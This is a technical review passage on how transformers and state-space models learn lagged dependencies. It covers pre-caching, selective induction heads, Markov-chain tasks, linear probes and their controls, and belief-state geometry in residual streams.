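In Nichani and colleagues' solution, each position stores its parent's symbol for a later position to use. Researchers disagree about how often transformers compute things in advance like this. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations. In "pre-caching", training makes the model compute something at one position because it will be useful at a later one. In the "breadcrumbs" account, the model computes only what helps with its current prediction, and the results are also useful at later positions.

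Myopic training can show whether earlier positions prepare activations for later ones (pre-caching) or later positions only reuse what was computed anyway. It prevents the loss at one position from changing what the model computes at earlier positions. A later head can still read the earlier activations, but training no longer rewards the earlier position for preparing them. If the model performs much worse with myopic training, the normally trained model relied on pre-caching.

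Wu and colleagues first tested this on a synthetic task with known lags. At each step n, the model reads a random number x(n) and a switch that is on with probability p. The correct output is x(n) when the switch is off and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers when it is on. A model can compute each sine when the number arrives and add up the stored results later, or it can wait and compute all ten sines when the switch is on.

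Two-layer transformers with ordinary training computed the sines early. At position n, a linear probe could read sin(10x(n)) after the first layer, but it could read the sines from earlier positions only after the second. The probe couldn't have computed the sine itself, because sin(10x) has almost no linear relationship with x. With p = 0.01, the model still computed each sine, though there was a 90 per cent chance that it would never be needed. With p = 1, the ordinary model's loss was 0.0074, while the myopic model's was 1.26, the same as always answering zero.

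A head can reach back ten steps with or without myopic training, so the myopic model struggled because of the amount of computation left for the last layer. Copying the coin toss requires no computation in advance, because the toss is already in the residual stream at its own position and a single head can fetch it. Under Wu and colleagues' method, that head can still learn which earlier position to read.

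Dependencies that need two layers of attention are harder to learn without pre-caching. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) describes a task in which the model must work out which symbols most often follow the letter A. The first layer has to record at each position whether the previous symbol was an A, which doesn't help predict the next symbol because that symbol is random. Myopic models failed to learn this task. A model that covers a fixed lag in two hops would face the same obstacle, because the value stored at the halfway position doesn't help with the prediction made there.

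Evidence from ordinary text is mixed on how much pre-caching matters. Wu and colleagues measured a loss of 3.28 for the small language model GPT-2 with normal training, 3.40 with myopic training and 5.33 when the model couldn't use earlier positions. Most of the benefit of context therefore came without pre-caching. The gap between normal and myopic training widened in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, although those runs started from normally trained models. Rofin and colleagues found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 2.53 for normal training and 3.29 for myopic training.

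A difference in method may explain part of this. Wu and colleagues let the later loss train the matrices that turn earlier activations into keys and values. Rofin and colleagues block the gradient after the keys and values are computed, so the later loss can't train those matrices through earlier positions, though it can still adjust the query at the later position. Their method removes more than preparation, so the larger gap is weaker evidence that the models plan ahead.

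How far ahead models prepare also seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on an artificial grammar computed information mainly about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths through a graph also computed information about much later tokens.

Rofin and colleagues give another reason a position may hold information it doesn't need. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that helps with the prediction at one position will also appear at others where it has no use. If a probe finds a lagged value at a position that doesn't need it, the model may have stored it there for use at later positions, or it may just be running the same computation everywhere.

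## How does a transformer find the lag when it changes between sequences?

An attention head that always attends 19 positions back doesn't help with a sequence that has a lag of 13. A model that handles both lags must use the sequence itself to determine where to attend. Induction heads do this in a limited way, by finding an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copying what followed it.

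If the current symbol has occurred several times, an induction head can average the symbols that followed it. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues prove in *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) that two layers with one head each are enough for this.

An induction head can look back any distance, but it predicts the next symbol from the current one, which is a lag of 1, so it counts the wrong pairs when the lag is 2. The two-layer model of Nichani and colleagues can count pairs at a longer lag, but only at the lag stored in its first layer.

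### A task with a hidden lag

D'Angelo and colleagues designed a task in which the lag k changes between sequences but the transition table P stays the same, so a model must choose the lag for each sequence. P(a, b) is the probability of symbol b when the symbol k steps earlier was a.

The ideal predictor averages the predictions for all the candidate lags:

p(next symbol = b) = Σ w_k P(s(T + 1 − k), b), summed over the candidate lags k.

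Here s(i) is the symbol at step i and T is the last step the model has read. The weight w_k is the probability of lag k given the sequence so far. Since all lags are equally likely at the start, w_k is proportional to the likelihood

L_k = P(s(i − k), s(i)) multiplied over all steps i after the longest candidate lag.

As the sequence grows, the weight of the true lag approaches 1. The ideal predictor then matches a maximum-likelihood rule, which uses only the lag with the highest L_k.

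Counting what follows every possible context needs far more data than choosing between lags. With five symbols and lags of up to 3, there are 125 contexts, so a sequence of 128 steps contains each about once on average. With lags of up to 5, there are 3,125 contexts. A model that chooses between lags can learn the table P during training and needs the new sequence only to identify the lag.

### The three-layer circuit

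D'Angelo and colleagues worked out by hand a set of weights that solves the task. They used a simplified transformer with no feedforward layers, in which each layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it.

The first layer scores the candidate lags at every step. The head at position i attends only to the positions i − k for the candidate lags, and its attention score for each is log P(s(i − k), s(i)). Softmax undoes the logarithm, so the attention weight on lag k is

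q(i, k) = P(s(i − k), s(i)) / Σ P(s(i − j), s(i)), summed over the candidate lags j.

The weight q(i, k) measures how well lag k explains the symbol at step i compared with the other candidate lags. The head copies each earlier symbol together with a code for its position, so q(i, k) ends up in the slot numbered i − k.

The second layer gathers these scores from the whole sequence, but scores for different lags can share a slot. For example, the score for lag 2 at step 10 and the score for lag 1 at step 9 are both in slot 8, so a head that averaged the two positions would mix them. If there are three consecutive candidate lags, a head can avoid this by attending only to every third position. Three such heads, each starting one position later than the previous one, cover the whole sequence.

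The third layer uses the gathered scores to decide where to look. Its head attends only to the positions T + 1 − k, which hold the symbols that would determine the next one under each lag. The attention weight on lag k is

exp(βq̄_k) / Σ exp(βq̄_j), summed over the candidate lags j,

where q̄_k is the average of q(i, k) over the sequence and β controls how sharply the head favours the best score. With a large β, nearly all the attention goes to the lag with the highest average. The head copies the symbol at that lag, and the output layer applies the table P to it. D'Angelo and colleagues call this circuit a selective induction head.

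The activations at the last position therefore contain evidence about each candidate lag, and that evidence changes from sequence to sequence.

### A short sequence by hand

Suppose the only symbols are A and B, the candidate lags are 1 and 2, and each symbol repeats the one k steps earlier with probability 0.9, where k is the lag. The sequence so far is A B B B A B A B, the true lag is 2, and the model has to predict the ninth symbol. The first two symbols are random, so scoring starts at step 3.

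| Step | Symbol | One step back | Two steps back | Score for lag 1 | Score for lag 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | B | B | A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 4 | B | B | B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | A | B | B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | B | A | B | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 7 | A | B | A | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 8 | B | A | B | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | | | | 0.37 | 0.63 |

At step 3 the symbol matches the one before it but not the one two steps back, so lag 1 scores 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. At steps 4 and 5 the two earlier symbols are the same, so neither lag fits the new symbol better. At the last three steps, lag 2 fits better. With a large β, the third-layer head attends to position 7 and copies the A there, and the model gives A a probability of 0.9.

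An ordinary induction head gives each symbol a probability of one half here, because the earlier Bs were followed by B twice and by A twice. A longer sequence wouldn't improve the prediction, because with a lag of 2 the odd and even steps form two independent chains, so the current symbol contains no information about the next one.

The ideal predictor multiplies probabilities, whereas the circuit averages scores. The likelihood of lag 2 is 0.1² × 0.9⁴, or 0.00656, which is 81 times the likelihood of lag 1. Lag 2 therefore gets a weight of 81/82, and A gets a probability of 0.89. The circuit matches this probability if β is about 16.5. For this chain, the matching β is about 2.75 times the number of steps scored, because the ideal predictor accumulates evidence while the circuit averages it, so no fixed β can match the ideal predictor at every length. D'Angelo and colleagues set β to 100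 in their hand-built circuit, which makes it overconfident after only six steps, but after a hundred steps the evidence usually justifies near-certainty.

### What trained models learned

D'Angelo and colleagues then trained three-layer transformers from scratch, both the simplified kind and standard ones with learned embeddings. Each training step used 256 new sequences, each 128 symbols long, from a five-symbol alphabet. The sets of lags were {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, {1, 3, 4} and {1, 3}. They measured accuracy by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities of the next symbol and the model's.

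With enough heads in the second layer, the hand-built circuit did as well as the maximum-likelihood rule, and both kinds of trained model matched the circuit. In a model trained on lags of 3, 5 and 7, the attention patterns in the first and third layers were nearly identical to the circuit's. On sequences with different lags, the third-layer head shifted its attention to the position each lag required.

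The second layer matched less closely, with similar but not identical diagonal stripes. The circuit gives every position in the sequence its own slot, but some models stored the scores more compactly. Standard transformers with 64-dimensional embeddings reached optimal accuracy on sequences of 128 steps. In another test, trained models with only one head in the second layer did better than a one-head version of the circuit, which can use only 42 of the 125 informative steps when the lags are 1, 2 and 3. D'Angelo and colleagues could not work out how the trained models did this.

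The evidence is therefore good for the first and third steps of the algorithm and weaker for the second. It consists of attention patterns and prediction accuracy, without any interventions on the model. A more direct test would insert the gathered scores from a sequence with a lag of 3 into one with a lag of 1 and check whether the third-layer head changes where it attends.

D'Angelo and colleagues tested two-layer attention-only models on lags of 1, 2 and 3, with one or three heads in each layer, and every combination they tried failed. Adding layers beyond the third didn't help. These results fit the circuit, because a head can't use the gathered scores to choose a position until an earlier layer has gathered them. However, the experiments don't prove that two layers can never solve the task.

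In the hand-built circuit, the number of heads that the second layer needs depends on which scores would collide in the same slot. Lags of 1 and 3 need only two heads, because two neighbouring positions can share a head without a collision. Lags of 1, 3 and 4 need four heads, because the score for lag 4 at step 12 and the score for lag 3 at step 11 both belong in slot 8, so each head can attend only to every fourth position. With five lags, trained models improved as the number of second-layer heads rose to five, and then stopped improving.

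With only two candidate lags, whatever they are, one head is enough if the third layer is different. This is probably because the two scores at each step always add up to 1, so either one determines the other. Trained models with two candidate lags were closer to the ideal average than to the maximum-likelihood rule on short sequences, where the two differ most.

### Does the true lag always score highest?

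The circuit selects the right lag only if the true lag has the highest average score in the long run. D'Angelo and colleagues prove this for two candidate lags, and the argument is short. Let p(b) be the table's probability of symbol b given the symbol at the true lag, and r(b) its probability given the symbol at the wrong lag. The next symbol follows p, so the expected difference between the two scores is

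Σ p(b)[p(b) − r(b)] / [p(b) + r(b)] = ½ Σ [p(b) − r(b)]² / [p(b) + r(b)].

The two sides are equal because Σ [p(b)² − r(b)²]/[p(b) + r(b)] simplifies to Σ [p(b) − r(b)], which is zero. The right-hand side is never negative, so on average the true lag scores at least as high as the wrong one.

In the chain from the worked example, this difference is 0.64 when the two earlier symbols differ and 0 when they are the same. If the true lag is 2, they differ half the time, so the average difference is 0.32. If the true lag is 1, they differ only one time in ten, so the average is 0.064. Even the ideal predictor then needs about five times as many steps to collect the same evidence. Like the forecasting methods described earlier, the circuit has difficulty when neighbouring values are similar.

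With three or more lags, each score also depends on how well all the other candidates explain the symbol. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that the true lag has the highest expected score when the symbols at the candidate lags are independent of one another, but they don't prove it for the general case. They tested the general case numerically with 12 lags between 1 and 30 and 1,000 random transition tables, using 1,000 sequences for each combination of table and lag. The true lag had the highest expected score every time. This makes frequent exceptions unlikely, but random tables could easily miss a rare or specially constructed one.

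Even where the claim holds, it concerns long-run averages. If a transition with zero probability in the table appears at a candidate lag, the ideal predictor rules that lag out at once. The circuit only gives the lag a score of 0 for that step, so on a short sequence the lag may still have the highest average.

A more serious restriction is that the transition table P is fixed in the weights of both the first layer and the output layer. Suppose the circuit from the worked example receives a sequence in which each symbol differs from the one two steps back with probability 0.9. Whenever the two candidate symbols differ, lag 2 will usually score 0.1 and lag 1 will score 0.9. The circuit would then select the wrong lag with high confidence, even though the sequence is just as regular as before.

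### Mixtures of lags within one sequence

A follow-up, *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026), keeps the transition table fixed but lets the lag vary within a sequence. At every step, the generator picks lag k with probability λ_k, then draws the next symbol from the table. Each sequence has its own hidden weights λ, so the model has to estimate how often each lag applies.

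The first layer of their circuit calculates the same scores as before. The head then writes each score into a slot numbered by its lag, so scores for different lags stay separate and one head per layer is enough. The second layer averages the scores, and the third turns them into estimates of λ. D'Angelo and Flammarion show that this amounts to one step of mirror descent, an optimisation method suited to weights that must be positive and add up to 1. The step starts from equal weights and shifts weight towards the lags that best explain the sequence.

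For m candidate lags, the estimate of λ_k after one step is proportional to exp(ηmS_k), where S_k is the sum of the scores for lag k and η is the step size. D'Angelo and Flammarion prove that with η = 1/(m + 1) this estimate agrees with the ideal one to first order when the evidence is weak. In the eight-symbol example, the scores for lags 1 and 2 total 2.2 and 3.8, so the one-step estimate for the weight of lag 2 is 0.74. The ideal estimate is 0.68 if all mixtures are equally likely beforehand. Both are far below the 0.988 from the earlier calculation, because a single position that favours lag 1 is strong evidence against a constant lag of 2 but is quite normal in a mixture.

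Three-layer models with a single head per layer learned to match the estimate from one step of mirror descent, and their first-layer weights closely resembled the true transition table. On longer sequences, one step is no longer close to the ideal, and five-layer models did about as well as two steps. But running mirror descent until it converges gives the maximum-likelihood weights, which predict worse than the weights from stopping early.

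D'Angelo and Flammarion argue that the fixed table is a plausible simplification of language. A language model can't memorise every long context, but it could store the statistics of word pairs in its weights and use the current text to determine which earlier words matter.

### Estimating the transition table from the sequence

Other studies instead draw a new transition table for every sequence but keep the positions that matter the same. Rajaraman and colleagues trained transformers on Markov chains of order m, in which the next symbol depends on the last m symbols together. The ideal method extends the induction head by finding every earlier place where the same m symbols occurred in a row and counting what came next.

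Earlier constructions needed two layers and m heads, where each first-layer head fetched one of the last m symbols. Extra layers can replace the extra heads. The first layer joins each symbol to the one before it, the second joins that pair to the pair two places back, and each further layer doubles the length again, so the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of m. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that a standard transformer can handle chains of any order with three layers and one head per layer, largely because of layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size. In their experiments, two-layer models with one head learned chains of order up to 4, and three-layer models learned order 8, the highest they tried.

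A sequence with a lag of 8 is also a chain of order 8, so these models could learn to predict it. They would match all eight previous symbols, though only one matters, and would need far more data than a model that looks for the lag. Transformers can also use partial matches. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) examines models trained on second-order chains. The models' first-layer heads copy the symbols at lags 1 and 2, and the second layer still gives some attention to positions that match only one of them. When the most recent symbol was the better predictor in the training data, the models gave more weight to a match at lag 1 than to one at lag 2. But training fixes these weights for all sequences, and a hidden lag would require them to change with the context.

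Transformers with enough layers can find other kinds of hidden structure in a new sequence. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) tests this with 16 symbols, each standing for a pair of values that follow separate Markov chains. Both the transition tables and the code that assigns symbols to pairs change with every sequence. After 1,024 steps, an ideal predictor that knows that symbols stand for pairs loses 0.038 bits per symbol compared with one that knows the tables and the code. A predictor that treats the symbols as an ordinary 16-symbol chain loses 0.124 bits. Two-layer transformers lost 0.13 to 0.14 bits, so they gained nothing from the hidden structure, but eight-layer models with more training lost only 0.040. The next symbol always depends on the current one in this test, so the results don't directly show whether transformers can find lags.

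Feder and Urbanke also tested models on sequences unlike any in their training data. They trained transformers on a version with a fixed code for the pairs and then shuffled the symbols without changing the model. They calculated from the training data alone that the ideal predictor would keep losing 2.24 bits per symbol however long the sequence was. After 1,024 steps, the transformer was losing 2.31 bits per symbol. If models that select a lag behave the same way, one trained on lags of 1 to 3 would keep choosing among those three in a sequence with a lag of 4.

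For a series of numbers, regression takes the place of counting. Suppose that x(t) = ax(t − k) + ε(t), where both a and k change between sequences. Such a series consists of k separate series, interleaved and sharing the coefficient a. For each candidate lag, the best-fitting coefficient is

â_k = Σ x(t)x(t − k) / Σ x(t − k)²,

and the lag whose fit leaves the smallest squared error is the most likely one if the noise is Gaussian. D'Angelo and Flammarion cite several studies in which transformers learned to do linear regression on the examples in their input, by a process similar to gradient descent. In those tasks, however, each answer directly follows its question, so the model never has to find out which earlier value matters.

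### State-space models

Mamba, the state-space model described earlier, can also estimate a transition table from the sequence with only one layer. In *From Markov to Laplace*, Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) trained it on binary chains whose transition table changed with every sequence. Its predictions closely matched the ideal ones, which come from counting what followed each context and adding a small constant to every count. A one-layer transformer failed at this task.

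Mamba could do this because it contains a short convolution, which combines the last few symbols before they enter the hidden state. A window of m + 1 symbols covers m symbols of context and the symbol that follows them, so the model can add one to the right count at each step. Models with a smaller window or no convolution did not learn the task, but a simplified version that kept the convolution and removed the gates did.

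The hidden state has to hold all these counts. Bondaschi and colleagues prove that for binary chains of order m, any recurrent model that stays close to the ideal predictions needs a state whose size in bits grows at least in proportion to 2^m, which is about a million when m is 20.

This limit doesn't apply when the lag is hidden but the transition table is known. A recurrent model would need to store only the most recent symbols, up to the longest lag, and a running score for each candidate lag. For a binary sequence with a lag between 13 and 20, that is 20 bits and eight numbers. A short convolution window would not reach back that far, so the model would also have to learn to keep the last 20 symbols in order. The chains that Bondaschi and colleagues used do not test whether a model can learn this.

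They did test whether Mamba can change what it remembers. In some sequences a special symbol appeared just before the transition table changed, and the model learned to clear its state at that symbol. *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* (2026) reports a similar advantage without an explicit signal. In text generated from 50 hidden topics, a small Mamba model kept predicting well as the context grew, while a comparable transformer got worse after a certain length. In both tasks a model does better by forgetting what came before the change, but when the lag is hidden, it has to keep old symbols until it has inferred the lag.

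## What can a probe read about the past, and what does that show?

A network that must keep old symbols until it has inferred the lag should still contain them when it makes a prediction, which a probe can check. If a single probe recovers the toss from 20 steps back, the network may have found the lag, or it may retain every recent toss equally well. A lag probe is therefore a set of probes, one for each distance into the past.

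### Building a lag probe

For the 20-step coin-toss copy, a researcher records every layer's activations at position t − 1, just before the model predicts step t. For each layer and each distance j from 1 to, say, 40, a separate linear regression estimates the toss U(t − j) from those activations. The researcher fits the regressions on one set of sequences and scores them on another by R², the share of the toss's variance that the estimates explain. The researcher then plots R² against j, with one curve per layer. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) describes such a grid of linear probes for Meta's language model Llama-2-7b, one for each layer and nearby position. Its probes for the previous token correspond to j = 2 here, because j counts back from the item the model is about to predict.

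The shape of the curve depends on how the model stores the past. The table gives R² for four simple cases when the lag is 20.

| What the activations contain | j = 1 | j = 2 | j = 10 | j = 20 | j = 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last 20 tosses, each in its own unit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The latest toss, and the one an attention head fetched from step t − 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A single trace that keeps 0.9 of its old value at each step | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
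| The sum of the last 20 tosses | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

A peak at k suggests that the model has picked out the lagged value. A transformer should show this peak, because it can leave the other tosses at their own positions. A recurrent network must keep the other 19 tosses too, so if it has learned the copy, the curve should stay high up to k and then drop abruptly. A smooth decay has no peak or abrupt drop at 20, and it would look much the same whatever lag the network had trained on.

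A low, flat curve can mean that the model stores a total rather than the separate values. In Wu and colleagues' task, the output is sometimes the sum of ten earlier sines, and all ten sines correlated with a single direction in the last layer. A linear probe can recover only a tenth of each sine's variance from such a sum. A high, flat curve that continues well past k is more likely to come from the data, for example from an input that repeats or hardly changes.

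When the lag differs between sequences, a probe can be trained to predict the lag itself. Suppose each binary stream has a lag between 13 and 20, and the probe is a linear classifier that reads the activations at the last position. A linear classifier such as logistic regression would learn nothing useful from the raw symbols alone. Each symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the lag, so the best fit gives every symbol a weight of zero. If the linear probe succeeds, that is therefore good evidence that the network has compared symbols across time. Success with a nonlinear probe would be weaker evidence, because the probe could compare the symbols itself even if the activations held only the last 40 symbols.

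A third possible target is the time since an event, such as the number of steps since the pulse in the delayed square wave. A probe can sometimes work this out from position alone. If the pulse always starts at step 10, the time since the pulse is the position minus 10, and a transformer's positional encoding supplies the position. Randomizing the starting step reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because later positions still tend to be further from the pulse.

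*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching a given hidden state into a model will succeed. Earlier states succeeded more often, so the study includes two controls for position. One gives every state at a position the same random label, so a probe can learn the labels only by recognising the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves only the link between label and position. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

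### Controls

Test data should come from sequences that the probe was not trained on. Neighbouring positions often have similar activations and labels, and a random split of one sequence places each test position close to a training position. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, using probes for a set of slowly changing probabilities. In their worst example, R² was 0.88 with a random split, 0.64 when the probe trained on the first fifth of the positions and was scored on the rest, and 0.74 on a different sequence. They suggest that the short training stretch may also have covered too little of the probabilities' range, so leakage between neighbouring positions may not explain the whole drop to 0.64. The choice of split usually mattered little, as the median R² across combinations of model and data source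 was 0.986 with a random split and 0.976 on different sequences.

The most important comparison for a recurrent model is an untrained network with the same design. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained LSTMs on tasks such as translation and next-word prediction. They then trained a classifier to take one hidden state and name the word a given distance away, choosing among about 1,000 words. The classifier identified these words more accurately from untrained LSTMs than from any of the trained ones, so a high score for a lagged word would not have been evidence of learning.

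For the coin-toss copy, the comparison should cover the whole curve, because an average over all j could hide opposite changes at different j. An untrained network's curve typically decays smoothly. Training on a lag of 20 should raise the curve up to j = 20 and may lower it beyond that, since older tosses don't help with the task.

Zhang and Bowman also found that the amount of training data for the probe matters. With all the available labels, probes for parts of speech did only 3 percentage points worse on the untrained LSTM than on the best trained model. With 1 per cent of the labels, probes on the untrained LSTM did worse than a rule that always gives a word its most frequent tag. They suggest that a probe with plenty of data can memorise which tags go with which combinations of neighbouring words, and that an untrained network preserves those combinations well enough for this to work.

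Control tasks test for memorisation directly. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes training the same probe on arbitrary labels that it can learn only by memorising. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the arbitrary one. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports that linear probes tend to have high selectivity and nonlinear ones low selectivity, which is one reason to limit a probe's capacity. When the target is the lag in force, the control labels should be made by swapping labels between whole sequences. Shuffling them between single positions would give one sequence many different labels, so a probe that only recognised sequences would still score higher on the real task than on the control.

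In a transformer, the residual stream before the first layer is another baseline, because it contains only the current item and its position. If the inputs are independent, probes there should do no better than chance at j = 2 or beyond. Wu and colleagues confirmed that their input layer correlated only with the number the model had just read. In language models, the word codes at the input can account for much of a probe's success. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* reports that a probe for the tense of a sentence scored 84 per cent on a simple model that started with pretrained word codes and 60 per cent on one that started with random codes. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

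With autocorrelated inputs, this baseline is above zero. If each input is ρ = 0.95 times the previous one plus fresh noise, the input just read predicts the input at distance j with an R² of ρ^(2(j − 1)), which is 0.90 for j = 2 and 0.14 for j = 20. Likewise, if a model stored only the value from 19 steps back, a probe for the value from 20 steps back would reach an R² of 0.90.

A researcher can correct for this by changing the target. The best linear estimate of an input from its two neighbours is 0.499 times their sum, so the probe can try to read the remainder:

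V = U(t − k) − 0.499[U(t − k − 1) + U(t − k + 1)].

In this kind of series, V is uncorrelated with every input except U(t − k). If the noise is Gaussian, V is also independent of the other inputs, so no function of them, even a nonlinear one, can help predict it. A probe can then read V only if the activations contain information from exactly k steps back. But V has only 5 per cent of the input's variance, so a little noise in the activations can hide it. Independent inputs are still better when the researcher can generate the data.

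### Belief states

The theory of optimal prediction also implies what a probe should look for. Suppose that a source moves between a few hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. An observer who knows the rules but sees only the symbols can assign a probability to each hidden state, and this distribution is the belief state. If η is the row of probabilities before symbol x arrives, the belief state afterwards is

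η′ = ηT(x) / (the sum of the entries of ηT(x)),

where row a, column b of the matrix T(x) is the probability that a source in state a emits x and moves to state b. As *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes, this distribution determines the probabilities of all possible futures, so an ideal predictor needs nothing else from the past.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a source that repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees 0, 1 knows that the random bit comes next. After 1, 0, the next symbol is equally likely to be the 0 or the 1 of the cycle. The next symbol is therefore 0 or 1 with equal probability in both cases, but the belief states differ. The symbol after that is certain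 to be 0 in the first case and is 1 with probability 0.75 in the second. A recurrent network that didn't keep the two belief states distinct would predict that later symbol less accurately.

In delayed copying, the source's hidden state is the list of the last k tosses. The observer has seen them all, so the last k symbols determine the belief state. With k = 20 there are about a million possible lists, too many to regress onto one probability per list, but 20 linear probes, one per toss, can specify the same belief state. If the lag is unknown, the belief state also includes a probability for each candidate lag, and the list must be as long as the longest candidate lag.

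Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sources with three to five hidden states and fitted a linear regression from the residual stream to the belief state. One source has three hidden states and emits three symbols, and its possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. A two-dimensional slice of the 64-dimensional residual stream closely reproduced this fractal. The match emerged gradually during training and held on the 80 per cent of the data that the regression had not used. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle.

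Their second source is closer to a lagged dependency. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match, so the third depends jointly on the values at lags 1 and 2. It has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between the transformer's representations of these states with the distances between the states themselves, and found an R² of 0.95. For distances between next-bit predictions, the R² was only 0.31, so the transformer kept distinctions it didn't need to predict the next bit. The regression fit well only when it received the activations of all the layers together.

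Shai and colleagues cite a proof that an ideal recurrent network must hold everything about the past that helps predict the future. They call the implication for transformers much less obvious, but hypothesise that each position's residual stream, taken across all layers, must hold the same information. The coin-toss copy shows that this isn't strictly necessary. A transformer with one head can predict every toss perfectly while the residual stream at position t − 1 contains only two of the last 20 tosses, as in the second row of the table. The other 18 remain available at their own positions. A transformer doesn't have to represent the belief states linearly either. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built one that solves the task with the third bit without doing so.

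Balcells and colleagues looked for belief states in six open language models that had not been trained on such sources. They gave each model 20,000 letters from one of 40 sources and fitted linear probes near the end of the sequence, where the model's predictions had stopped improving. The best layer's R² ranged from 0.83 to 0.99 across models and sources. They chose the sources from a range that language models were already known to predict well, so the result may not extend to harder ones.

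A high R² alone doesn't show that a model tracks the source's distant past. Balcells and colleagues tested this by feeding the models simpler sequences, in which each letter was independent or depended only on the one before it. They then probed for the belief state that the full source would imply given only the last 1 to 20 letters. For three of the four kinds of source, the probes did surprisingly well even on these simpler sequences. Probes usually scored higher on activations from the full source once the window was long enough, but for some settings there was no difference. This difference in scores is therefore better evidence of memory than the R² itself.

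*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) makes a similar comparison. A small model learned from text in which a hidden variable switched among eight states, and a control model learned from text with the same eight states but without the rules for switching. The probe's R² was only about 0.08 higher for the first model. A run of text from one state is a good clue to that state, so most of the score didn't depend on learning how one state leads to the next.

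### Information that can no longer help

The belief-state theory specifies what information a predictor must keep, but a trained model may also keep information it doesn't need. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* compared sentence models trained on varied text with models trained only on past-tense sentences, which didn't need to distinguish tenses during training. In one pair of models, a probe for tense scored 82.9 per cent on the model trained on varied text and 82.8 per cent on the one trained only on the past tense.

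The forum post about the random coin, described earlier, goes further because its sequences were built so that, after a certain point, knowing the coin's outcome provably couldn't improve any prediction. Removing the direction in the residual stream that separated the two outcomes raised the loss while the coin still mattered and had no effect on accuracy afterwards. The lack of effect doesn't prove that the model had stopped using the coin, because the information could remain elsewhere in the model. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) removed a probe's direction from small sequence models and fitted a new probe, which came within 0.02 of the old accuracy in 58 of 60 cases, so the information had survived. But the coin's irrelevance doesn't depend on the ablation, since it follows from how the sequences were built.

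The author expected a narrower residual stream to make the model drop the coin, but it didn't. One explanation in the post is that attention can fetch the coin again from the position where it appeared, so the stream's width doesn't truly limit memory. Narrow transformers did lose information when the author trained them on sequences with many coins spread over six phases, and the narrower models dropped the oldest coins first.

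The author concludes that the models forget by age as well as by relevance. However, none of the coins compared were still relevant, so the test compared only older and newer irrelevant information. The oldest coin was also the furthest back in the input, so an attention head that reads distant positions less reliably would produce the same order of forgetting. The author proposes repeating the test with a state-space model, which can't look back at earlier input.

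Transformers sometimes lose recent information. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, probes on the last token of a name, such as the last piece of "The Eiffel Tower", became worse at recovering the tokens before it, and even that token itself. Probes on other tokens in the same texts did not get worse in this way. The loss is at one position, and the earlier tokens still have their own residual streams.

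### Pre-registered tests of encoding by need

Another forum post tested the rule that the residual stream encodes a feature if and only if predicting the next token requires it. Its author trained transformers with 0.27 to 13 million parameters on seven kinds of data, including games of Othello, music by Bach and city routes. The model trained on Bach didn't need the beat within a bar to predict the next pitch, and in an early result, a probe for the beat did only 0.006 better on the trained model than on an untrained one. This fitted the rule, but the author hadn't predicted it. For two further data sets, the author published numerical predictions before training the models.

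The first was maze navigation, with 100,000 mazes of 8 by 8 cells and a six-layer model of 2 million parameters. The author argued that the next step depends on the current cell and the goal, so late in the path the model shouldn't encode the starting cell. The author therefore predicted that a probe for the starting cell would be at most 0.10 more accurate on the trained model than on an untrained one. With a small nonlinear probe and mazes that the probe hadn't seen, accuracy was 0.20 on the trained model and 0.05 on the untrained one, a gap of about 0.15.

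The author then weakened the rule. Attention might carry items from distinctive positions forward whether or not the model needs them, but features that the model would have to compute from several items should still be absent if they were unnecessary. The next test used web-server logs from NASA, and it had one feature of each kind:

| Feature | Prediction for the gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
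| Starting cell of the maze | at most 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Size of the first request in a session | at least 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Number of large responses so far | at most 0.10 | 0.29, or 0.22 after controlling for position |

The size of the first request fitted the revised rule, but the running count contradicted it. After seeing this result, the author added the position control, because the count tends to grow with position and the trained model encoded position more sharply than the untrained one. With the control, the gap was still more than twice the limit.

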